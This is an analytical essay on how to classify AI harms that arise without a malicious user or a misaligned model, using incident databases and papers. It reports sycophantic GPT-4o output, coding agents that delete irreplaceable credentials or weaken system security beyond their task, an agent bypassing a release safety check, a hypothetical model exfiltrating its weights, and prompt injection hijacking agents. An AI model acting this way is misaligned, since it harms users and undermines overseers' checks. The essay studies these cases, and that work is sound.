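# AI harms without a malicious user or a misbehaving model

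## The usual division of AI risk and what it leaves out

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause harm, from a wrong answer to a medical question up to, in the most extreme scenarios, humans losing control of the technology. People who study it usually attribute the harm either to someone who uses the system to hurt others or to a system that works against what its makers wanted. This division leaves out cases in which people are hurt even though no user meant harm and the model did not knowingly act against the intent of its developer or user.

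*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells such a case. A 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition at college came across warnings about table salt and wanted to stop eating chloride altogether. When he looked for a substitute, an answer from ChatGPT named bromide as one. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

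The man was trying to look after his health and thought he was being careful. The chatbot answered a question, as OpenAI built it to do. Whether its answer counts as a fault is debatable. Illingworth put the same question to four chatbots in 2026, and none made that mistake, but their answers left things out in ways a reader could not detect.

### Misuse and accident

The older way of sorting AI risks divides them into accidents and malicious use, which researchers worked out separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers give a system the wrong objective. It kept to practical problems with existing techniques, on the ground that scenarios about superintelligent machines led to needless speculation. Two years later, *The Malicious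 Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and others, covered people and organisations that deploy or compromise AI to undermine someone else's security.

By 2019, dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach, according to the essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). The essay describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, such as by forging a video to disrupt an election or using a cheap drone that finds its own target. Accidents are harms caused by a system behaving in unintended ways, and the standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road.

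Misuse and accidents call for different remedies. People who worry about misuse want to keep powerful tools away from bad actors, for instance by reviewing research before publication. People who worry about accidents want systems that are interpretable, so that humans have some insight into what the algorithm is doing, and robust, so that new situations don't cause catastrophic failures. A policymaker who accepts this division will therefore focus on malicious people or incautious engineers.

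### The structural view

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both halves of the usual division focus on the last step in what is often a long chain of causes. They give the example of Europe's railways, which on one well-known reading helped to bring about the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede. The example still illustrates the missing kind of risk, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

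This view differs from the other two on what would have prevented the harm. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient or more competent engineer. In both cases, changing one agent lowers the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from situations in which changing one agent leaves the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

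AI can also create risk by changing its surroundings. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after a first attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

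Pressures on a company can also make its AI systems less safe. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

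The Uber crash is better evidence than the railways that incentives can kill, but it is an awkward example of a separate kind of risk, because one engineer would have prevented the death by leaving the brake on. Defenders of the structural view would have to reply that another team under the same pressure would have made some other dangerous trade-off, which is plausible but hard to prove. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, avoids this problem by treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than as a fixed list of risks. The crash can then be partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives (one commenter on the post thought it wrong to describe it simply as an accident). On this reading, one can sensibly ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, but not what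 share of AI risk is structural.

In practice, many writers turned the perspective into a third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Dafoe by then worked, published a scheme with four areas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It defines AGI as systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It adds that the four areas apply to harm from AI in general.

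| Area | Definition | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives answers that survive human checking although it "knows" they are wrong |
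| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that it would | The real world is complex | An AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

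The older division leaves out cases like the power-grid example. The AI running the grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it sends too much current through the line. The line burns out and people lose their electricity, even though there is no attacker and the AI is not pursuing its own aim. Shah and colleagues expect the same problem in hospitals, where staff often pass on important information by word of mouth. An AI with access only to the digital records would make decisions without that information.

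The boundary between a mistake and misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which DeepMind's researchers define broadly. A system counts as knowing something if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, so that it could in principle predict the output, even if it could not put the reason into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason lies outside the system. Flattery that a chatbot learned because human raters rewarded it during training is misalignment, as is a lending model's bias against a minority. Misalignment, the category with an "adversary" in it, therefore includes much ordinary bad behaviour that involves no plotting.

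Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and do not cover every risk. They grouped together harms that respond to similar countermeasures, and many concrete scenarios involve several areas. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

The case of the man who ate bromide shows how much the warning leaves open. He intended no harm, which rules out misuse. It does not count as a mistake, because a mistake has to cause harm directly and this harm depended on three months of his own decisions. Nor is it a structural risk, since one person could have prevented the harm by behaving differently. Whether the chatbot had enough information to warn him depends on what he typed. If he never mentioned eating the bromide, it lacked the decisive fact, as in the funeral case. If he did, a model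 trained on medical texts probably had what it needed, and the case is closer to misalignment.

Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk but work on only two. They leave out mistakes, which they think are much less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks, which often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), has the same emphasis and uses the older term "accidents" for what the paper calls mistakes.

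### Where other schemes put honest harm

Other recent classifications have not resolved where such harms belong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If someone acts on a fact that a chatbot invented, the incident falls under two of them. The invention is a malfunction, while the person's tendency to accept it without enough scrutiny, known as automation bias, is a systemic risk.

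*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats accidents, like competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as an "amplifier" that makes these three kinds of risk worse. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any single category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) sorts risks into five areas, mostly by what the damage affects, such as critical systems or the integrity of information, so intent plays little part in its division. It does note that risks now emerge across tool use and organisational processes as well as from single outputs.

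Some papers still use the two-way division alongside these schemes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts harmful human objectives with autonomous behaviour that diverges from what people intended. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers accidents and malicious users, and includes an argument for worrying less about accidents. Because developers train models to avoid harm, the argument goes, an AI with an innocent objective is increasingly unlikely to find and carry out a plan that overtly harms anyone. This is reasonable for overt harm, but it doesn't cover harm that the system lacks the information to recognise. For example, a system with no record of the wear on a transmission line would not identify sending current through it as harmful.

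Risks outside the usual categories get less attention. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, debate about openly available AI has focused mostly on builders and users with bad intent, and often overlooks inappropriate deployments and well-intentioned developers. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that organisations have received far less study than the dangers of powerful systems.

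### Models, systems and agents

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content, and today it usually learns to do so from data. A system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A recital in the *AI Act Documents* makes the same distinction in European law, explaining that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

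An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human supervision. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, remember, browse the web or operate a computer. EU law does not define the term, but the European Commission holds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the existing rules apply.

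Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, used the distinction between model and system to answer privacy complaints, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites the dispute as an example of how ambiguous these terms are, but attributes the different outcomes across countries mainly to differences in privacy law.

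Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI itself, so an examiner can look for it by studying the model. For mistakes and structural risks, which can cause harm without a culprit, the examiner also has to study the setting: which records the model can read, what it can switch on or off, and who checks its work. A model that is harmless as a writing aid could be dangerous in a grid control room.

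### Providers, deployers and users

The EU's AI Act names two of the roles people have around an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal and non-professional activity. In everyday speech, the user is the person who operates the system or acts on its output. If a software firm sells a diagnostic system to a hospital, the firm is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor reading the screen is the user. The man with the bromide was a user with no deployer between him and OpenAI.

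The chain from developer to user often includes more than one company. For example, one company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The company that trained the model knows it best but never sees the chatbot's customers.

The Act also gives "misuse" a second meaning. Its "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use outside the provider's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, even without ill will. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes its coding terms from the Act, so someone who uses a tool for the wrong job in good faith can count as a misuser. By contrast, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mainly malice in mind, and DeepMind's definition requires an intention to cause harm.

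### Three mechanisms

Harm without misuse or misalignment can come from misplaced trust, when a person acts on a system's output more often than its accuracy in that situation warrants. It can also come from unclear scope, when someone gives an agent a harmless goal without stating its limits. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), an agent instructed to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Finally, people, software and procedures can each do their part and still cause damage in combination, because risk depends on the structure of the system, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains in terms of safety engineering.

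## What counts as a harm without misuse or misalignment

A harm belongs to this class if no user meant harm and the model did not knowingly act against the intent of its developer or user. Both conditions can be hard to apply, because a user who means well can still be careless, and researchers disagree about when a model does something "knowingly".

### Malice, carelessness and due care

Malicious users want the harm. Careless users do not, but they skip a precaution that a sensible person in their position would take. Users who take due care check what they reasonably can, and the harm happens anyway.

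*A Different Approach to AI Safety* compares a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon or handle carelessly. A system built for harm is more like a weapon from the start, and the proceedings give the example of PoisonGPT, a model for spreading misinformation. The condition that no user is malicious therefore has to extend to builders, because an honest person who repeats a falsehood from such a model spreads harm that its builder intended.

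The proceedings add that a user's ability matters too, because intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. Ability also affects what counts as careless. A lawyer who has read warnings about invented court cases has less excuse for not checking that a case exists than a tenant using a chatbot for the first time.

The man who ate bromide was probably careless, since he ate an unfamiliar chemical on the basis of a chat, but he still meets the condition about users because he was not malicious. *Who Owns This Agent?* likewise counts an operator as benign if they do not seek the harmful outcome. It adds that this is a statement about intent, and leaves open how bad the harm was and whether the operator is responsible for it.

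### What a model can know

Shah and colleagues use a broad definition of "knowingly", under which a system counts as having known about the factor behind a harmful output if a probe could be trained to detect that factor, even if the system has nothing like awareness. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a system learns to trade shares through training that rewards it for making money and penalises it whenever someone catches it trading on inside information. The system may end up "honestly believing" that its fraud is legitimate, but it still counts as misaligned under this test because the cause lies in its training. If a system designs a new chemical compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, the test treats that as a mistake, because the cause lies in the chemistry.

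A mistaken model lacks the information or the skill to recognise that its output will do harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The system lacked skill, since a better reader could have recognised the sarcasm from the text.

A model can also cause harm while behaving within specification, which means doing what its provider designed and described, including making the errors the provider described. Suppose a provider states that its scan-reading tool misses five tumours in every hundred. The tool is working as described if it misses five, even though each miss is an error, but not if it misses twenty.

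A harmful output can belong to this class whether it was a mistake or within specification, but the distinction affects where to look for a remedy. If the system made a mistake, an investigator looks for the fact or skill it lacked. If it behaved within specification, the investigator has to ask who decided that its error rate was acceptable for the job.

### The grid

Combining the three kinds of user with the three kinds of model behaviour gives nine cells, of which four belong to the class.

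| | Model knowingly acts against intent | Model is mistaken | Model behaves within specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is malicious | Outside: misuse and misalignment together | Outside: misuse, even if the attack goes wrong | Outside: misuse, as when a fraudster asks for a polite letter |
| User is careless | Outside: misalignment | **In the class**: a cook puts glue on a pizza because a chatbot suggested it | **In the class**: a lawyer files an unchecked citation from a tool that is known to invent some |
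| User takes due care | Outside: misalignment | **In the class**: operators check their records, but nobody recorded the worn power line that the AI overloads | **In the class**: a doctor reads a scan again after the tool has missed a tumour, and misses it too |

The grid covers only one user and one model for each harm. Many real cases also involve a deployer, such as the hospital that bought the scan-reading tool, but no row covers the deployer's conduct.

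### An invented citation

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and one of the cases it cites does not exist. If the lawyer cites the case in a filing without looking it up, the lawyer is careless. The model is within specification, because the provider has warned that it sometimes invents things and it does so about as often as expected.

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a faulty ChatGPT update, that it had used its tests for hallucination, the invention of false statements, more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back.

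Under DeepMind's test, an invented citation would count as misalignment and no longer belong in this class of harms if a probe could show that the chatbot had internally represented the case as fictitious. The lawyer and the judge, who have no probe, would see no difference. It makes more sense to keep invented citations in the class unless someone produces such evidence.

### A chatbot that flatters

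In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them too much. By OpenAI's account, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

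People tend to rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

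In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set either to flatter them or not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. A company that trains on its users' ratings could therefore end up with a flattering model even if nobody at the company wanted one.

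The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so it provides little evidence about people in serious distress. Lawsuits allege much worse harm to such people. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

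A distressed person looking for support is not malicious, and neither are the users who pressed the thumbs-up button. Misalignment is harder to rule out. Shah and colleagues define it broadly enough to include such flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery, so the update went against the developer's intent.

It is much less clear that the model did so knowingly, in the ordinary sense of the word. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model registered flattery as unwelcome. It gave the kind of answer that training had rewarded, so on this reading the case belongs in the class as a mistake. Arguing that the model was within specification because OpenAI chose the reward signals seems too generous to the company. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, described such behaviour as an unintended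 side effect of trying to be useful and supportive.

DeepMind's researchers have a good reason to use "know" broadly, because they sort risks by remedy, and better training and oversight might fix both a flattering model and a scheming one. The broad sense is less useful for deciding which harms have a culprit, because it counts almost any fault that a model picks up in training as misalignment. The narrower sense, in which the model has to register that someone would object, is closer to what people mean when they accuse someone of acting knowingly. However, it requires evidence about a model's internals, which is often hard to get.

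### A stranger's hidden instruction

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file so that an agent reads it and obeys the attacker instead of its user. Harms from these attacks do not belong in this category, because the attacker is malicious. A literal reading of the two conditions would include them, since the user means no harm and the agent may not detect that anything is wrong. The condition about users should therefore cover everyone who deliberately shapes what the system does, including outsiders.

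*Who Owns This Agent?* instead counts prompt injection as unintentional harm. That suits its purpose of tracing a misbehaving agent back to the account that runs it, because an honest owner is not trying to hide. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes all adversarial manipulation from its definition of unintended behaviour, because it studies risks that arise without an attack.

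### Is overreach misbehaviour?

The largest disagreement about the class concerns agents that do too much. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth looked like an outdated settings file but held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live service. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted it. The agents also removed the rubbish, so they would have passed an ordinary test of ability.

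Qu and colleagues call such actions overeager and define them without reference to what the agent believed. An action is overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive. An agent that only considers deleting a file has not been overeager. The definition works well for measurement, but it leaves open whether the agent misbehaved or misunderstood.

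Much overreach is a mistake under DeepMind's definition. For example, an agent might delete a file of passwords, which is harmful because no other copy exists and the user wanted to keep it. If the agent had no way of learning either fact, the cause lies outside the system, and the case still counts as a harm without misuse or misalignment. The deletion would be harder to call a mistake if the agent had opened the file and seen the passwords, because it could then have predicted the damage.

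Jones and colleagues classify similar behaviour differently. They developed AutoElicit, a method that rewords harmless tasks until an agent does something unsafe. In one case, an agent asked to create a restricted account on a computer changed the login settings for the whole system in a way that weakened its security. They call this a "goal alignment failure", because the agent made a coordinated effort towards a harmful result that the user did not want. They contrast it with a general mistake, such as clicking Delete instead of Save when the agent has understood that the user wants to keep the file.

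They tell the two apart by reading the reasoning the agent writes as it works. A plan to change the settings for everyone points to an alignment failure, while a plan to save the file followed by the wrong click points to a slip. They concede that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

Part of this dispute is about words. Jones and colleagues say the agent changed the settings because it misread an ambiguous instruction. It meant to make the change but did not realise the user would object. They reserve a separate category, "agentic misalignment", for agents that pursue objectives of their own. Their alignment failures therefore include cases where the agent was trying to help, which is not what most people imagine when they hear "misaligned".

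The two papers differ on what should happen as models improve. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information and expect more capable systems to make fewer of them. Jones and colleagues exclude errors that better capabilities would probably fix, and regard the remaining errors as a more basic failure to work out and respect what the user wants. If overreach declined steadily as models became more capable, it would look more like a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense.

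One result from Qu and colleagues fits neither account neatly. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 1.1 per cent of runs in one agent product and 27.7 per cent in another. The rates were lowest in the product that stops to ask before continuing. Such a large difference between products fits poorly with DeepMind's view of misalignment as a property of the model itself, although the model may always have the same tendency to overreach and the software may be blocking it.

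Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats overreach as a category of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.
- It makes an honest mistake about how far the effects will reach, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
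- An attacker has hijacked it through prompt injection.
- It is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice.

Even these categories overlap. Anthropic's examples of overeager behaviour include an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server, which sounds just as much like an honest mistake. In another example, a safety check blocked an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. This is closer to a knowing violation, because the agent had met an explicit limit and gone around it. Some vagueness is acceptable for Anthropic's purposes, since its defence is to block the action whatever the reason.

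The size of the class depends heavily on which reading is used. *SNARE* (2026) ran harmless tasks 10,000 times on combinations of four agent products and five models, and found overreach in 19.51 per cent of the runs. It designed the tasks to provoke overreach, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. If overreach is misalignment, as a strict reading of Jones and colleagues implies, nearly all the runs with overreach fall outside the class, which leaves slips of execution, missing information and people's misplaced trust in correct or nearly correct systems. Anthropic's reading includes these runs as one of the main branches of the class. DeepMind's definition would include some and exclude others, depending on what each agent could have known.

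Defining misalignment as knowingly acting against someone's intent favours keeping most of these cases in the class of harms without misuse or misalignment. An agent can act on purpose without knowing that the action is unwelcome. A cleaner who throws out a box of letters along with the old newspapers means to throw out the box, but isn't disloyal if they don't know the owner wants it. The class therefore includes harm by an agent that misjudges what it may do, but not harm by one that recognises a limit and works around it.

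### Krueger's objection to "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that it is harmful to use the word "accident" for outcomes that involve neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats such as human extinction. He expects that companies will release AI systems recklessly and that the people responsible should know better. Calling the result an accident, he argues, makes it sound unpredictable and excuses them. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, whereas almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

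Rohin Shah, later the DeepMind paper's first author, replied that "accident" does imply blame when it refers to products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" removed blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed that outside product releases, "accident" does convey a lack of blame.

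Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who think of a disaster as an accident may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. He later explained that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options.

Other commenters disagreed about how the word "accident" is ordinarily used. Steven Byrnes pointed out that a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and everyone would blame him. Olivier Coutu answered under Krueger's post on the forum LessWrong that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests nobody is at fault. Erich Grunewald noted that people in aviation use it for any unplanned loss. When someone proposed "recklessness" instead, Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel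 reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for somebody else.

Shah's argument about the word "accident" is stronger, at least for products, but Krueger's underlying point about foresight still holds. Krueger wrote in a reply that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and this applies directly to systems that behave within specification. If a tool makes two errors in every hundred cases and a hospital uses it for 10,000 cases, the hospital should expect about 200 errors, even though nobody can tell which patients they will affect.

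### Whose values an outcome expresses

A different objection is that looking for a guilty or innocent party may be misguided. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defines the usual categories by who wanted the outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it, and in an accident it happened through error when those in power did not want it. She then describes a case that fits all three categories.

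A businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his company thrives or struggles. He suspects that if enough people buy such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping certain twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

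The AI's strange values win, which suggests misalignment. Bob chose the outcome knowingly, which suggests misuse. The legislators and engineers may have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes come from many choices driven by different values, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's wishes. She regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

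Bob's AI has values of its own, so on the grid his case counts as misalignment and falls outside the class. The case would be harder to place if the systems faithfully did what each owner asked, and the harm came from thousands of owners asking for the same thing. No model would then be misaligned, and Bob would not be malicious in the usual sense, because he does not want the bad future. But he has thought about it and decided that his business matters more, which is worse than forgetting to check a citation.

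The careless row therefore has to cover people who foresee a harm and accept it, as well as people who never thought about it. Grace would call Bob a misuser. The advantage of reserving "misuse" for people who aim at harm is that the word then refers to the people access controls and criminal penalties are meant to stop, and not to ordinary customers like Bob. But it also means that harms without a malicious user will include some caused by people who behaved quite badly.

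### Fault without malice

People can be at fault for harm they did not intend. A careless user is one example, but someone can also be at fault when a careful user relies on a model that behaves within specification. For instance, a doctor might harm a patient because a hospital bought the wrong tool. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* describes "inappropriate deployments", in which an organisation releases an immature system or people misunderstand what a system can do. Nobody has abused the system in such cases, but the proceedings say that they often come from a lack of due diligence in establishing its capabilities and limits.

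The flattering update to ChatGPT is the best-documented example of fault on the provider's side. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not measure it in any of the tests that decided whether a model could launch. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so the company launched it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

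People can blame OpenAI for harm to its users without claiming that it meant to harm them. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother who is suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against the company for negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

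## How often such harms appear in incident records

No public record has a category for AI harms that involve neither misuse nor misalignment. The closest source is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of events in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did. Several research groups have sorted these events by cause, and their results roughly show how often nobody intended harm.

### How an event becomes an incident

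The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections of incident reports, opened in November 2020 and belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its definition of an incident covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so an accusation in a lawsuit can enter the database before any court has ruled on it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors review it and group it with others about the same event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026.

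The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), language models sort news events into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident, and unrelated stories. People curate the smaller AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository by hand.

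### Malice and its absence in 499 incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took the two hand-checked databases and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers went through all the incidents and noted every failure that had contributed to each one, using a list of 14. These were among the most relevant:

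- Malicious use, in which someone uses AI to facilitate harm to others, appeared in 198 incidents, more than any other failure.
- Undisclosed or unwelcome use, in which people expected human work and got AI output, appeared in 80.
- Hallucination appeared in 56.
- Improper use, in which someone relies on AI for a task that needs professional training or has to meet industry standards and does not review the output properly, appeared in 23.

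Subtracting the malicious cases leaves 301 incidents, or 60 per cent, but not all of these are harms without misuse or misalignment. Students who cheat with a chatbot are counted under undisclosed use, although they deceive their teachers on purpose. Another 86 incidents involve problems with how developers collected and used data, such as scraping personal information without consent. That harm does not depend on anyone trusting the model or giving it a vague instruction. None of the 14 codes records whether a model knowingly acted against its developer's or user's intent, so the remaining incidents could also include misalignment.

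The counts for the innocent-sounding codes can't be added together either, because one incident can have several codes. When a lawyer files a precedent invented by an AI, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use, and they regard both as necessary for the harm. The two codes together therefore cover between 56 and 79 incidents, or 11 to 16 per cent of the total. That range excludes other accidental failures, such as a chatbot producing gibberish.

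*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, instead assigns each incident one primary failure. This makes the totals easier to add up, but when a lawyer uses a citation that a chatbot invented, the coder has to choose either the chatbot or the lawyer as the cause.

The share of malicious cases also depends on the technology. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to impersonate people. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination was prominent for systems that produce text.

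### Six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to derive six mechanisms by which AI harms people. Three of them require somebody to intend harm and three do not.

| Mechanism | What happens | Ill intent needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
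| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Yes | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm | Yes | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Yes | Hackers word their prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased output | No | A program miscalculates how much home care disabled people need |
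| Failures of human oversight | People and the system fail as a team | No | Reviewers accept far too many accusations of cheating from voice recognition software |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the place where someone has put it | No | Scheduling software gives shop workers unpredictable hours |

The home care program in Arkansas mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of the people in the scheme. Many of them lost hours of care although their health had not changed. Neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program.

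Voice recognition software checked recordings from an English test that immigrants took for British visas, to detect people who sat the test for others. Over three years, it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before the testing organisation invalidated a result. Despite the implausible rate, they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, but it is unclear whether they had any training in comparing voices.

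Integration harm is the hardest of the six to notice because it can happen when nothing is broken. Chicago police installed ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Over the next six years, it sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before. A 2024 evaluation found that officers were then less likely to make an arrest and took longer to reach people who had called 911.

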